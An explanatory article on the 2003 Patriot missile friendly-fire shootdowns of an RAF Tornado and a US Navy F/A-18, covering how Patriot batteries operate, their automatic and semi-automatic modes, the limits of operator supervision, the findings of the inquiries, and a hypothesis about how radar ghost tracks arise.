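# The 2003 Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns and the Limits of Operator Supervision

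## What is a Patriot battery, and who decides when it fires?

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army has operated since the early 1980s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it twice shot down aircraft from its own side, which soldiers call fratricide. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names the two dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as UPI reported in *UK Faults Self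 And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004). The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war. Nine brought down ballistic missiles, and the other two were the friendly-fire shootdowns. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and much of what the public knows about the system's automation comes from him. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

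### The battery and the command posts above it

A battery is the smallest unit that fights with Patriot. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists its parts: a radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and an engagement control station, which is a shelter on the back of a truck. Only the control station has people in it during an air battle. The crew point the radar's antenna towards the expected threat, and it stays still while the beam moves electronically. This lets a single radar search the sky, follow targets, query aircraft and guide missiles in flight. A launcher holds four of the older PAC-2 missiles or 16 of the newer PAC-3, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual. The PAC-3 carries its own seeker and destroys a target by striking it.

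Three soldiers work in the control station. One runs the radios, and the other two sit at display consoles. Of those two, the officer is called the tactical control officer and the enlisted soldier is called the tactical control assistant. According to Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a student presentation at MIT, the officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while the assistant helps with information about the track and fires the missile. In 1987 the U.S. Army described the duties by console. The soldier at one started and monitored engagements, and the soldier at the other made sure that the battery did not engage friendly aircraft. The Army had therefore already foreseen the risk of fratricide.

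Up to six batteries make up a battalion, and they answer to its command post, the Information and Coordination Central. This is another truck-borne shelter with two consoles, one for the tactical director, who gives the firing orders, and one for an assistant. It has no radar, so it gets its picture of the sky over data links from the batteries and other headquarters. With that picture, its crew can do things that a lone battery cannot, such as fixing the position of a jamming aircraft from several bearings or having one battery look for a track that another has lost. When the battalion orders a shot in semi-automatic mode, an alert appears on the battery's console, and the battery's tactical control assistant acknowledges it and presses the engage switch.

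Authority to fire comes from higher still. Under the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the commander of all air forces in a campaign issues rules beforehand, including the rules of engagement (orders on when a unit may fire and on whose authority), the criteria for self-defence and orders dividing up the airspace. He can also direct fire in real time, by data link or voice, through an Air Force control and reporting centre. In 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia under a US Air Force general had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's ground-based air defences.

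The Tornado fell under an exception to this. The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence, and an anti-radiation missile is by definition an attack on the battery. Once the computer had labelled a track as an anti-radiation missile, the crew in the truck could decide alone whether to fire.

### One track, from detection to impact

When a battery's radar detects an object in its search sector, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and label. Once the track is stable, the computer reports it to the Information and Coordination Central.

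The next two questions are "What is it?" and "Whose is it?" (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). To answer the first, the computer classifies the track as an aircraft, ballistic missile, anti-radiation missile or another type, largely from its flight profile. A tactical ballistic missile burns its motor only at the start and then follows an arc to a target on the ground, whereas an aircraft flies under power and can turn or level off. The software compares the track with stored criteria for each type. People choose those criteria, and they enter many of the other values that govern an engagement when they set up the battery, so they make much of any decision to fire before the track exists.

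To answer the second question, the battery uses IFF, short for identification friend or foe. It sends a coded radio query, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Two of IFF's five modes matter here: Mode 1, which is unencrypted and which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder can fail without the crew knowing, as the Tornado's did. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot software nonetheless counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile. A missing reply therefore also affected the answer to the first question.

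The result appears on the two consoles as a symbol. The computer also keeps a ranked list of the most threatening tracks that are eligible for engagement, which the Army calls the to-be-engaged queue. Both the battery and the battalion have one. The officer checks the identification, looks at where the track would land if it is a missile, and applies the rules of engagement along with anything the crew has heard from outside. Bertuccelli estimated that detection and reports from other sensors take about 20 seconds, the officer's check takes 10 to 60 seconds, and selecting a launcher and loading the missile with data takes roughly 20 more. He gave the flight time of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, as three to four minutes. These are a student's estimates of the general scale, and real engagements varied a good deal.

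The computer then sends the launch command. The radar picks up the missile as it climbs, and the computer steers it towards the target by radio. In the last stage of a PAC-2 flight, the radar illuminates the target, and the missile receives the reflections and relays its measurements to the ground. The computer sends back corrections until the warhead goes off near the target. A person can still abort at any point before that. According to the 1987 manual, one drastic way is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which makes any missiles in flight destroy themselves but also stops the battery from searching for, tracking and querying aircraft.

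### What a person can do in each mode

Patriot has two engagement modes, and every step before the decision to fire can be the same in both. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, classifies and ranks targets, then waits for a person to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, it engages targets from the queue unless a person halts the engagement, and if it cannot engage the top target immediately, it may go on to the next. According to Hawley, the crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode, so the difference is that if the crew do nothing, Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

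People have some other ways to control the system in automatic mode. They can engage a target by hand, and they choose which mode to use. In 1987, they made that choice according to their unit's standing procedures. They can also keep the launchers on standby, because even in automatic mode the system cannot fire until a launcher is ready. US commanders adopted that precaution after the loss of the Tornado, and it is relevant to the loss of the F/A-18.

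*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it does everything and ignores the operator. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. Semi-automatic Patriot sits at about level 5 and automatic Patriot at about level 6. But the scale ranks only the formal allocation of the decision, not whether the operator has the time and information to use a veto. A veto may give the operator nearly as much control as an approval when there are several minutes and a good independent source of information, but it gives very little when there are only a few seconds and nothing to go on but the computer's own symbol.

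### Where the automatic mode came from

Hawley regards Patriot's semi-automatic mode as an ordinary step in the development of air defence, slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it. The automatic mode struck him as a break from that development. When he asked an engineer at the prime contractor where its logic had come from, the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first American defence against ballistic missiles to enter service. Safeguard dated from the early 1970s, and the United States gave it up after a short deployment as part of an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. It was built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer ran the engagement more or less by itself. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for that kind of war but wrong for Patriot, which works in lower and far more crowded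 air.

According to Hawley, the Army kept automatic mode because it was available and because some Cold War battles might have called for it. While Patriot was in development, some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal way of operating. Early results from studies Hawley took part in weighed against this, at least for use against aircraft, because the engagement logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the first units received Patriot in 1984, the tactical guidance was not to use automatic mode.

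The Army built Patriot mainly to fight aircraft, but from 1988 it upgraded the system to give it a limited ability against short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War it used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds. Engaging a missile is too fast and complicated for a person to work through each step, so the crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that classification and identification errors nearly caused fratricides in that war, but Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft. The Army was pleased with the result and kept using automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this, but by his own account it had no effect. His 2005 report with Mares and Giammanco is a later version of that paper.

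The link to Safeguard is uncertain because it rests on Hawley's recollection of a single conversation, and he tells the story as someone whose advice the Army had ignored. The shift to automatic operation is less open to doubt. Hawley and colleagues, writing for the Army's own laboratory, state that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring. Even without complacency, there was good reason for the change, because nobody had a slower method that would have worked against a Scud.

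Hawley therefore objects mainly to how the automatic mode worked, rather than to automation itself. It was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few decision leverage points, his term for places where an operator could influence the engagement logic while it ran. A crew could do little except let the process continue or stop it. Sheridan distinguishes sharing control, where the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other. Hawley and colleagues class the switch from semi-automatic to automatic for a ballistic missile as trading, which requires the operator to know when to take control back.

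### Supervisory control and the word "autonomous"

The crew's role is generally called supervisory control, or on-the-loop control. The machine acts, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. In manual or in-the-loop control, people make most of the decisions themselves. Sheridan arrived at the idea through space flight, where radio delays prevent controllers on the ground from steering a distant craft moment by moment, so some of the control has to move on board. In his definition, the supervisor deals with the world through a computer. For a Patriot operator, this means that an aircraft's track, its label and its place in the queue all arrive as the computer's output. This is true even in semi-automatic mode, so an operator who presses the button has not necessarily made an independent judgement. Hawley describes the Patriot crews' shift from manual to supervisory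 control as happening "by degrees" over some 25 years of upgrades, without matching changes in training or procedure.

An operator's best check on the computer is information from elsewhere, which for a battery comes mostly through the voice and data links to battalion headquarters. When the British inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors in the loss of the Tornado, it meant the battery's limited contact with headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual uses the word in a similar way, describing a battalion as "operating autonomously" when it works without a higher headquarters. Writers on automation use "autonomous" to describe a machine that runs without human guidance and with no possibility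 of intervention. By that definition Patriot was not autonomous even in automatic mode, and Hawley prefers "near-autonomous".

Some press reports confused the two meanings. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the system was "operating in autonomous mode", as if this were a console setting, and another FlightGlobal article stated that the autonomous mode had caused the misclassification. The inquiry instead attributed the misclassification to overly broad criteria. It treated the missing links as a separate problem that left the crew without the wider picture that might have led them to doubt the classification. In the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew launched the missile.

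## How did a Patriot crew come to shoot down a British Tornado?

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, belonged to the RAF's IX(B) Squadron and was flying from Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. It was the second of a pair within a larger group of coalition aircraft and, according to UPI, was returning from attacking anti-aircraft sites near Baghdad. The RAF records that the missile struck at 2348 UTC on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in accounts of the loss.

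Most of what the public knows comes from a six-page summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, which the Ministry of Defence released on 14 May 2004. According to the Ministry's *Military aircraft accident summary* (2003), its air staff write such summaries for Parliament in non-technical language after a Board has finished. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with parallel US Army investigations. Its work took 12 months, against a target of 14 weeks. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay to a study of the Tornado's IFF by the defence research company QinetiQ, and to American technical data in a format that British systems could not easily use. The summary includes little of the data behind the Board's findings. It has no aircraft speeds, for example,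 and no second-by-second record of the engagement. Press briefings fill some of the gaps, but their figures do not always agree.

### The descent and the launch

The mission went as planned until the return. Ground crew had tested the IFF before engine start and found it working. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the airmen went through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. As far as they knew, the IFF would reply correctly to any friendly radar that queried it. They kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and the pilot, Main, had just begun to descend. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), which drew on a briefing by a defence official, puts the start of the descent at 23,000 feet. The missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. Neither man had tried to eject, and the Board concluded that both died instantly.

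The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles aimed at coalition troops. They had successfully engaged one the day before, according to FlightGlobal, and were now monitoring up to 50 tracks. As the Tornado descended, their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and launched. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had travelled with another Patriot unit, writes that Army sources told him the display had shown a cruise missile. The Board's account of an anti-radiation missile is better supported, because the Board had the witness statements.

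The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, says that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. Both figures could be right if the minute covers only the decision to fire, but The Cove gives no source for its figure. FlightGlobal reports that the battery destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres, and The Times gives roughly the same distance, about 16 miles. The Times also describes this as one minute's flying time, but a Tornado would have had to fly well above the speed of sound to cover it in a minute. That speed fits an incoming missile better than an aircraft on its way to land.

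### Why the software labelled the aircraft a missile

The Board named eight contributory factors, the first of which was the criteria Patriot used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which do not all fly alike. Criteria broad enough to cover them all must accept a wide range of flight paths, which can include that of a fast jet descending towards the radar. The Board established that ZG710's flight profile met the criteria as it began its descent towards Ali Al Salem.

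Since the Tornado was following the published procedure, other returning aircraft could presumably have met the criteria too. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could. The ministry nonetheless cited "unique circumstances" (quoted in Flight International, 2004). If the RAF source was right, the flight path was fairly ordinary, and the unusual part was that the aircraft did not answer.

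The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. UPI adds that Patriot had no data specific to Iraq, and that an anti-radiation missile was unlikely when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. According to The Times, Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems during the whole war. On the third day of the air strikes, coalition commanders could not be sure what the Iraqi air force would do, but the Board's criticism concerns what the coalition already knew about Iraq's weapons and had not put into the computer.

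The missing communications equipment does not seem to explain this omission. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT engineering thesis on the accident, notes that a battalion would normally send information about local threats over the data link. This battery had no data link, but McCarthy argues that headquarters could have passed on narrower criteria over the voice relay and the crew could have typed them in at the console. If he is right about the console, the battery could have had narrower criteria before the Tornado took off.

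### Why the Tornado did not answer

The Board worked out the IFF failure largely by elimination. The battery's equipment for sending Mode 4 queries had worked throughout the engagement, so the problem was on the aircraft. The Board discounted external damage and concluded that the navigator, Williams, had not switched the IFF off, either by accident or on purpose. It firmly concluded that the IFF had a fault the airmen did not know about, but it was less sure what the fault was. A failed power supply was "the most likely explanation", because investigators had found that certain power failures might not show in the cockpit. The Times reported that a warning light should have come on, but the power failure had disabled that too.

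The fault may have been present for most of the flight. Under the procedures of the time, ground crew tested only Mode 4 before departure. An RAF Regiment unit equipped with Rapier, a short-range air defence missile, regularly checked departing aircraft's IFF and logged no fault with ZG710. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. McCarthy suggests that the Rapier unit may never have queried the Tornado, or may not have noted that it did not reply.

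According to UPI, radar units that had tracked the raid later said the Tornado's IFF had not worked after takeoff. If so, other people had evidence of the fault on their screens while the aircraft flew to Baghdad and back, and nobody told the two men on board.

### What the battery lacked

Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, so a Mode 4 failure should not have left the battery unable to identify them. But nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, so it could not recognise a Mode 1 reply from any aircraft. The Board established that the codes were missing but was less certain why, saying that the lack of voice and data connections to headquarters might have made them harder to obtain. According to McCarthy, the codes normally arrive over the data link, and without it the crew would have had to get them elsewhere and enter them by hand.

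The battery was therefore relying on Mode 4 alone, which weakened the crew's check on the computer's label. The lack of a reply had already counted towards the classification. According to The Cove, the crew queried the track again before they fired. The second query went to the same faulty equipment, so the lack of a reply gave the crew almost no new information, but it was also what they would have expected from a real missile.

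Battalion headquarters could have supplied evidence that did not depend on ZG710's transponder. The Cove points out that the lead Tornado's IFF was working. A crew with the full picture could have known that the supposed missile was one of a pair of aircraft and that it was following the published rules for the airspace. The Board thought a wider picture would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

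### Rules, training and routes

The Board concluded that the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft from "being classified as an Anti-Radiation Missile and then engaged in self-defence". The rules were weak because they let the crew fire based on the computer's classification alone, though no rules of engagement could have changed the classification itself. According to The Cove, the battery was under "weapons tight" orders, which limit fire to targets that the crew have identified as hostile. But a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile already counted as hostile. The crew complied with the rules in force. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the US Central Command investigation also found no negligence.

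The firing doctrine also encouraged the crew to fire. The Ministry of Defence states that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew were "fully trained", but in generic threats, with little attention to the specific threats from Iraq or to recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, and UPI says that the battery had reached Kuwait only a month earlier.

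The coroner, Andrew Walker, said at the inquest in Oxford in October 2006 that the crew had been inadequately trained, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). His finding is compatible with the Board's, because the crew had completed the training that the Army required, but that training had not prepared them for a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile.

The Board also concluded that the Tornado's route home contributed to the shootdown, along with the airspace control measures and a breakdown in planning and communication. Planners had written the return procedures for Ali Al Salem without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. Had they done so, the Board said, ZG710 "might have taken a different route". Walker also criticised the decision to place the battery so close to a busy flight path. Published accounts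 disagree about where the battery was, so it is hard to judge how easily planners could have kept it away from the flight path. The Times puts it on the border with Iraq, and McCarthy puts it near Camp Doha, the American headquarters in Kuwait.

The eighth factor was the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, which the Board called misleading. The summary does not explain why. There were also procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but Main and Williams did not know about the failure, so they had no reason to use them.

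### Which single change would have prevented the shot?

Announcing the summary's release, Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). Even so, some single changes would probably have saved the aircraft. The Board stated only one of these without qualification, saying that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

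Tighter criteria for labelling a track as a missile could have had the same effect. If they had excluded a Tornado in a fast descent, the crew would have had an unidentified aircraft on the display and no attack on the battery to answer. The Board plainly thought the existing criteria were too loose, but the ministry did not publish them, so outsiders cannot test whether a list of Iraq's own missiles would have excluded ZG710's flight path.

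Loading the Mode 1 codes, apparently the easiest remedy, would have helped only if the Tornado's IFF fault was confined to Mode 4. UPI took the report to mean that Patriot should have picked up the aircraft's Mode 1 signal, but it also described the fault as a complete power failure of the IFF. If that is right, the Tornado was probably not sending Mode 1 replies either, and the codes would have made no difference. The Board's wording leaves this possibility open, since it said only that the missing codes had increased the probability of the accident.

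Better communications would have made the shootdown less likely, though the type of link mattered. McCarthy thinks the voice relay was too slow for the crew to question headquarters in the minute they had. A data link would have shown them the battalion's air picture before the missile symbol appeared. Someone in the control station would still have had to notice that the symbol conflicted with that picture and decide in about a minute that the computer was wrong.

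The aircrew and their controllers had much more time to act than the Patriot crew. With a working cockpit warning, Main and Williams would have known to use the procedures for a failed IFF, although they might still not have been safe because the instructions were misleading. If UPI's account of the radar reports is correct, a query from a controller soon after take-off would probably have exposed the fault before they reached Iraq. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended such a check for every aircraft.

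The crew could also have waited. The Board judged that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. An anti-radiation missile keeps heading for the radar, whereas an aircraft coming in to land eventually levels off or turns. Waiting required no new equipment, software or codes, but a real missile could have destroyed the radar and left the troops behind it unprotected. The Board did not say in its summary how long a delay would have been enough, so it is unclear whether the track would have been reclassified within the minute the crew had. Whether the risk was worth taking depended on how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was compared with a returning coalition aircraft, and the crew's training in generic threats had given them little basis for judging that.

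## How did a US Navy F/A-18 come to be shot down?

After the loss of the Tornado, US commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but had them keep their launchers on standby. The computer would still select a track to engage, but no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at a track before the system could fire at it.

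They had good reason to want this. About 12 hours before the Tornado loss, a battery had automatically engaged a ghost track, a track of an object that does not exist, and fired a missile before the crew could override the system, according to a battle log quoted in the DefenseTech article *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*. Something similar had happened in 1991, when Patriot units fired 22 to 24 missiles at false targets, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Units then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

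Under the 2003 precaution, people controlled whether the launchers were available but did not approve shots at particular tracks. Once a launcher was ready, the computer fired at whichever track qualified. Making a launcher ready in automatic mode was therefore the last step before the shot if a qualifying track was in the queue, whereas in semi-automatic mode it was only a preparation.

### The F-16 near Najaf

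The standby order applied to the launchers but left the radars working. A pilot warned of a radar lock could not know whether the battery could fire. On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a US Air Force F-16 pilot who received such a warning fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery's radar. The missile damaged the radar but caused no casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the incident to 24 March, while CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* gives 25 March, probably because Central Command, the US headquarters in charge of the war, announced it that day.

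According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot might have mistaken it for an Iraqi radar and had done the right thing. Another F-16 pilot, quoted by Trench Art, said that Patriot radars had been regularly locking on to him and his colleagues, and that there was now one fewer to do it.

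Riggs was travelling with a Patriot unit and saw the missile hit. In a Register article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he recalls that white light filled his vision and everyone around him assumed they were under Iraqi mortar fire. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody was at the consoles to correct the error. Nobody has said publicly whether the battery's launchers were on standby at the time.

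The day before, a Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado after mistaking it for an anti-radiation missile. Now an American had hit a Patriot radar with a real one.

### The night of 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, flew from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Shortly before his death he wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", according to Riggs. On the night of 2 April, he and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the ship. Riggs puts the shootdown just after midnight. The user-edited Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, so the usual date of 2 April is probably the date in Washington or in UTC.

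The Patriot batteries in the area were protecting the 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north towards Baghdad. The division's route ran through the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint where prewar intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads. Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, shot down the F/A-18. Riggs had travelled with the battery but left before that night, which he reconstructed from unnamed Army sources.

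Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004, 20 months after the event. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also identified the aircraft as a missile. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending. With each report, the operators in all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

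The crews had seen many false tracks before, but Riggs's sources said this one was unlike any of them. The display marked it as a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on Echo Battery. The command post's display also showed a second object, which the system had labelled unknown.

Seconds before the predicted impact, the tactical director at the command post gave an order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries prepared to fire, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system engaged the track. Riggs's sources also say that an order to bring the launchers up set off an automated launch of two missiles.

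Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed about two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, and that they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. This account comes from NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news report, so its exact wording is unreliable. If the figure is roughly right, there was very little time for a hold-fire order, which would have made the missiles destroy themselves. An Army board nonetheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement.

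The display in Echo Battery's control station indicated that the missiles had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crew were euphoric. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was now tracking the other F/A-18, and the system changed its label from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha's crew had orders to launch, but they were further from the front and had more time. According to Riggs's sources, their officers waited, examined the track's flight data and did not fire. The second pilot got back to the carrier.

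### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts of the order conflict less than they seem to. According to The Washington Post, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley writes that the tactical director did not mean to order a launch. But in a passage of Central Command's summary included by NBC News Clone, the command post ordered the targeted battery to "launch status", after which two missiles launched. The investigators added that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining that status. The summary is close to Hawley's version. The Post may have mistaken an order to get ready, which led the system to fire, for an order to fire.

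The accounts of what the radars detected are harder to reconcile. According to Central Command's summary, the operators detected White's aircraft and mistook it for a missile, as with the Tornado. Hawley writes that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In his account, the track did not represent White's aircraft, and White was only "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

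To explain how a missile fired at nothing could hit an aircraft, Hawley infers that the battery fired a PAC-3, whose seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and picked up the F/A-18. His explanation depends on the interceptor being a PAC-3. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that PAC-3s were in short supply and that crews fired only four of them at Iraqi ballistic missiles, using PAC-2s for most intercepts. That count does not cover shots at friendly aircraft, so it does not show whether Hawley is right.

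Whether the crew could have caught the error also depends on what the track was. An operator could press a tab on the console to see more data on a track, including its speed. The speed should have exposed a mislabelled aircraft, but if the track was a ghost moving like a missile, the data might have made the crew more certain it was a missile. According to Riggs's sources, the missiles launched before anyone at Echo Battery could check. Alpha held fire after looking at the data, which is some evidence that the check was useful, at least for the second aircraft.

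The Army's position on the cause is closer to Hawley's than to Central Command's published summary, which gives no cause. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes a report by the command in charge of the Patriot units. That report listed "cluttered cyberspace", or interference between signals from many pieces of equipment, as a possible contributor to the loss of the US fighter. A later court ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), records the Army's conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery's performance. Hawley worked for the Army and discussed the case with its investigators, so his account may rest on the same findings.

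The ruling came in a lawsuit that White's widow, Akiko Ohata White, brought against Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. In its defence, Raytheon cited an August 2003 letter in which the Navy's commander in the region wrote that an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large surveillance radar, was correctly tracking White as friendly. The commander also raised the possibility that White had not switched on his IFF transponder. Raytheon wanted to show that the Army was at fault, but the letter came from the Navy, White's own service. If the AWACS crew knew he was friendly, the information was available within the coalition's air defences but did not reach the people deciding whether to fire.

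The public is unlikely to learn much more. In September 2008, the Secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, claimed a state secrets privilege over the battery's rules of engagement and operational orders, and over technical information about how Patriot's IFF and classification software work, how well they perform, and what natural or "induced" phenomena degrade them. Judge Stearns accepted the claim after reading a classified statement from Geren. He thought the family could make an initial case from public information, but he dismissed the suit because he thought Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without the secrets.

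Even the classified record may be incomplete. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night. Soldiers had often complained to him that the recorders broke down and spares were scarce. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's recorder and the battery's witnesses, but investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown may have had to rely heavily on what operators remembered seeing on their displays.

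### How a ghost track can arise

Ghost tracks were common well before 2 April. Riggs saw one at Camp Virginia in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers in the operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when a Raytheon employee opened the door and shouted at them not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Soldiers and commanders said they had never seen such tracks before operating in Kuwait, and Raytheon's on-site trainer could not get the system to reproduce them for practice.

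A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's internal information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists the failure to share such anomalies between Patriot sites as one of the war's problems.

Interference can produce false targets, as it did in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, stray signals from American equipment entered through the open back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software processed them as targets. The sources included AWACS aircraft, jamming pods on fighters and airport radars. Software changes and makeshift shrouds on the radars solved the problem within about a week. But those signals came from other kinds of equipment, and they do not explain why a false target in 2003 would have moved like a ballistic missile.

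Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed an explanation in 2004 in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He called it a guess because he did not have the classified data. He hypothesized that the interference came from a second Patriot radar.

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing its echo. It multiplies the delay by the speed of light and divides by two, because the pulse has travelled out and back. When two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft, the first radar receives the echo of its own pulse and places the aircraft correctly. A moment later, it may also receive the second radar's pulse, reflected off the same aircraft. If the first radar processes this pulse as its own, it calculates a greater distance from the later arrival and places a second, false object behind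 the aircraft.

Postol writes the extra path as dL = c·dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is how long after the first radar's pulse the second radar's pulse left, and dR is how much further the second radar is from the aircraft than the first. The ghost appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. In his example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true echo. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so it covers 30 kilometres in that time, and the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

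The ghost appears in the same direction as the aircraft but further away and, because the radar is pointed upwards, higher. An aircraft at an ordinary cruising height can therefore produce a ghost higher than airliners or fighters normally fly, at a height that a ballistic missile passes through on its way down.

The ghost also moves differently from the aircraft. For example, an aircraft might fly level at a height of 10 kilometres, directly away from the radar, at 250 metres per second (about Mach 0.85). If the delay stays at 0.1 milliseconds, the false positions are as follows.

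| Time (seconds) | Aircraft's ground distance (km) | Aircraft's height (km) | Ghost's ground distance (km) | Ghost's height (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.7 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 10 | 14.2 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| 15 | 8.8 | 10 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 25 | 11.3 | 10 | 22.5 | 20.0 |

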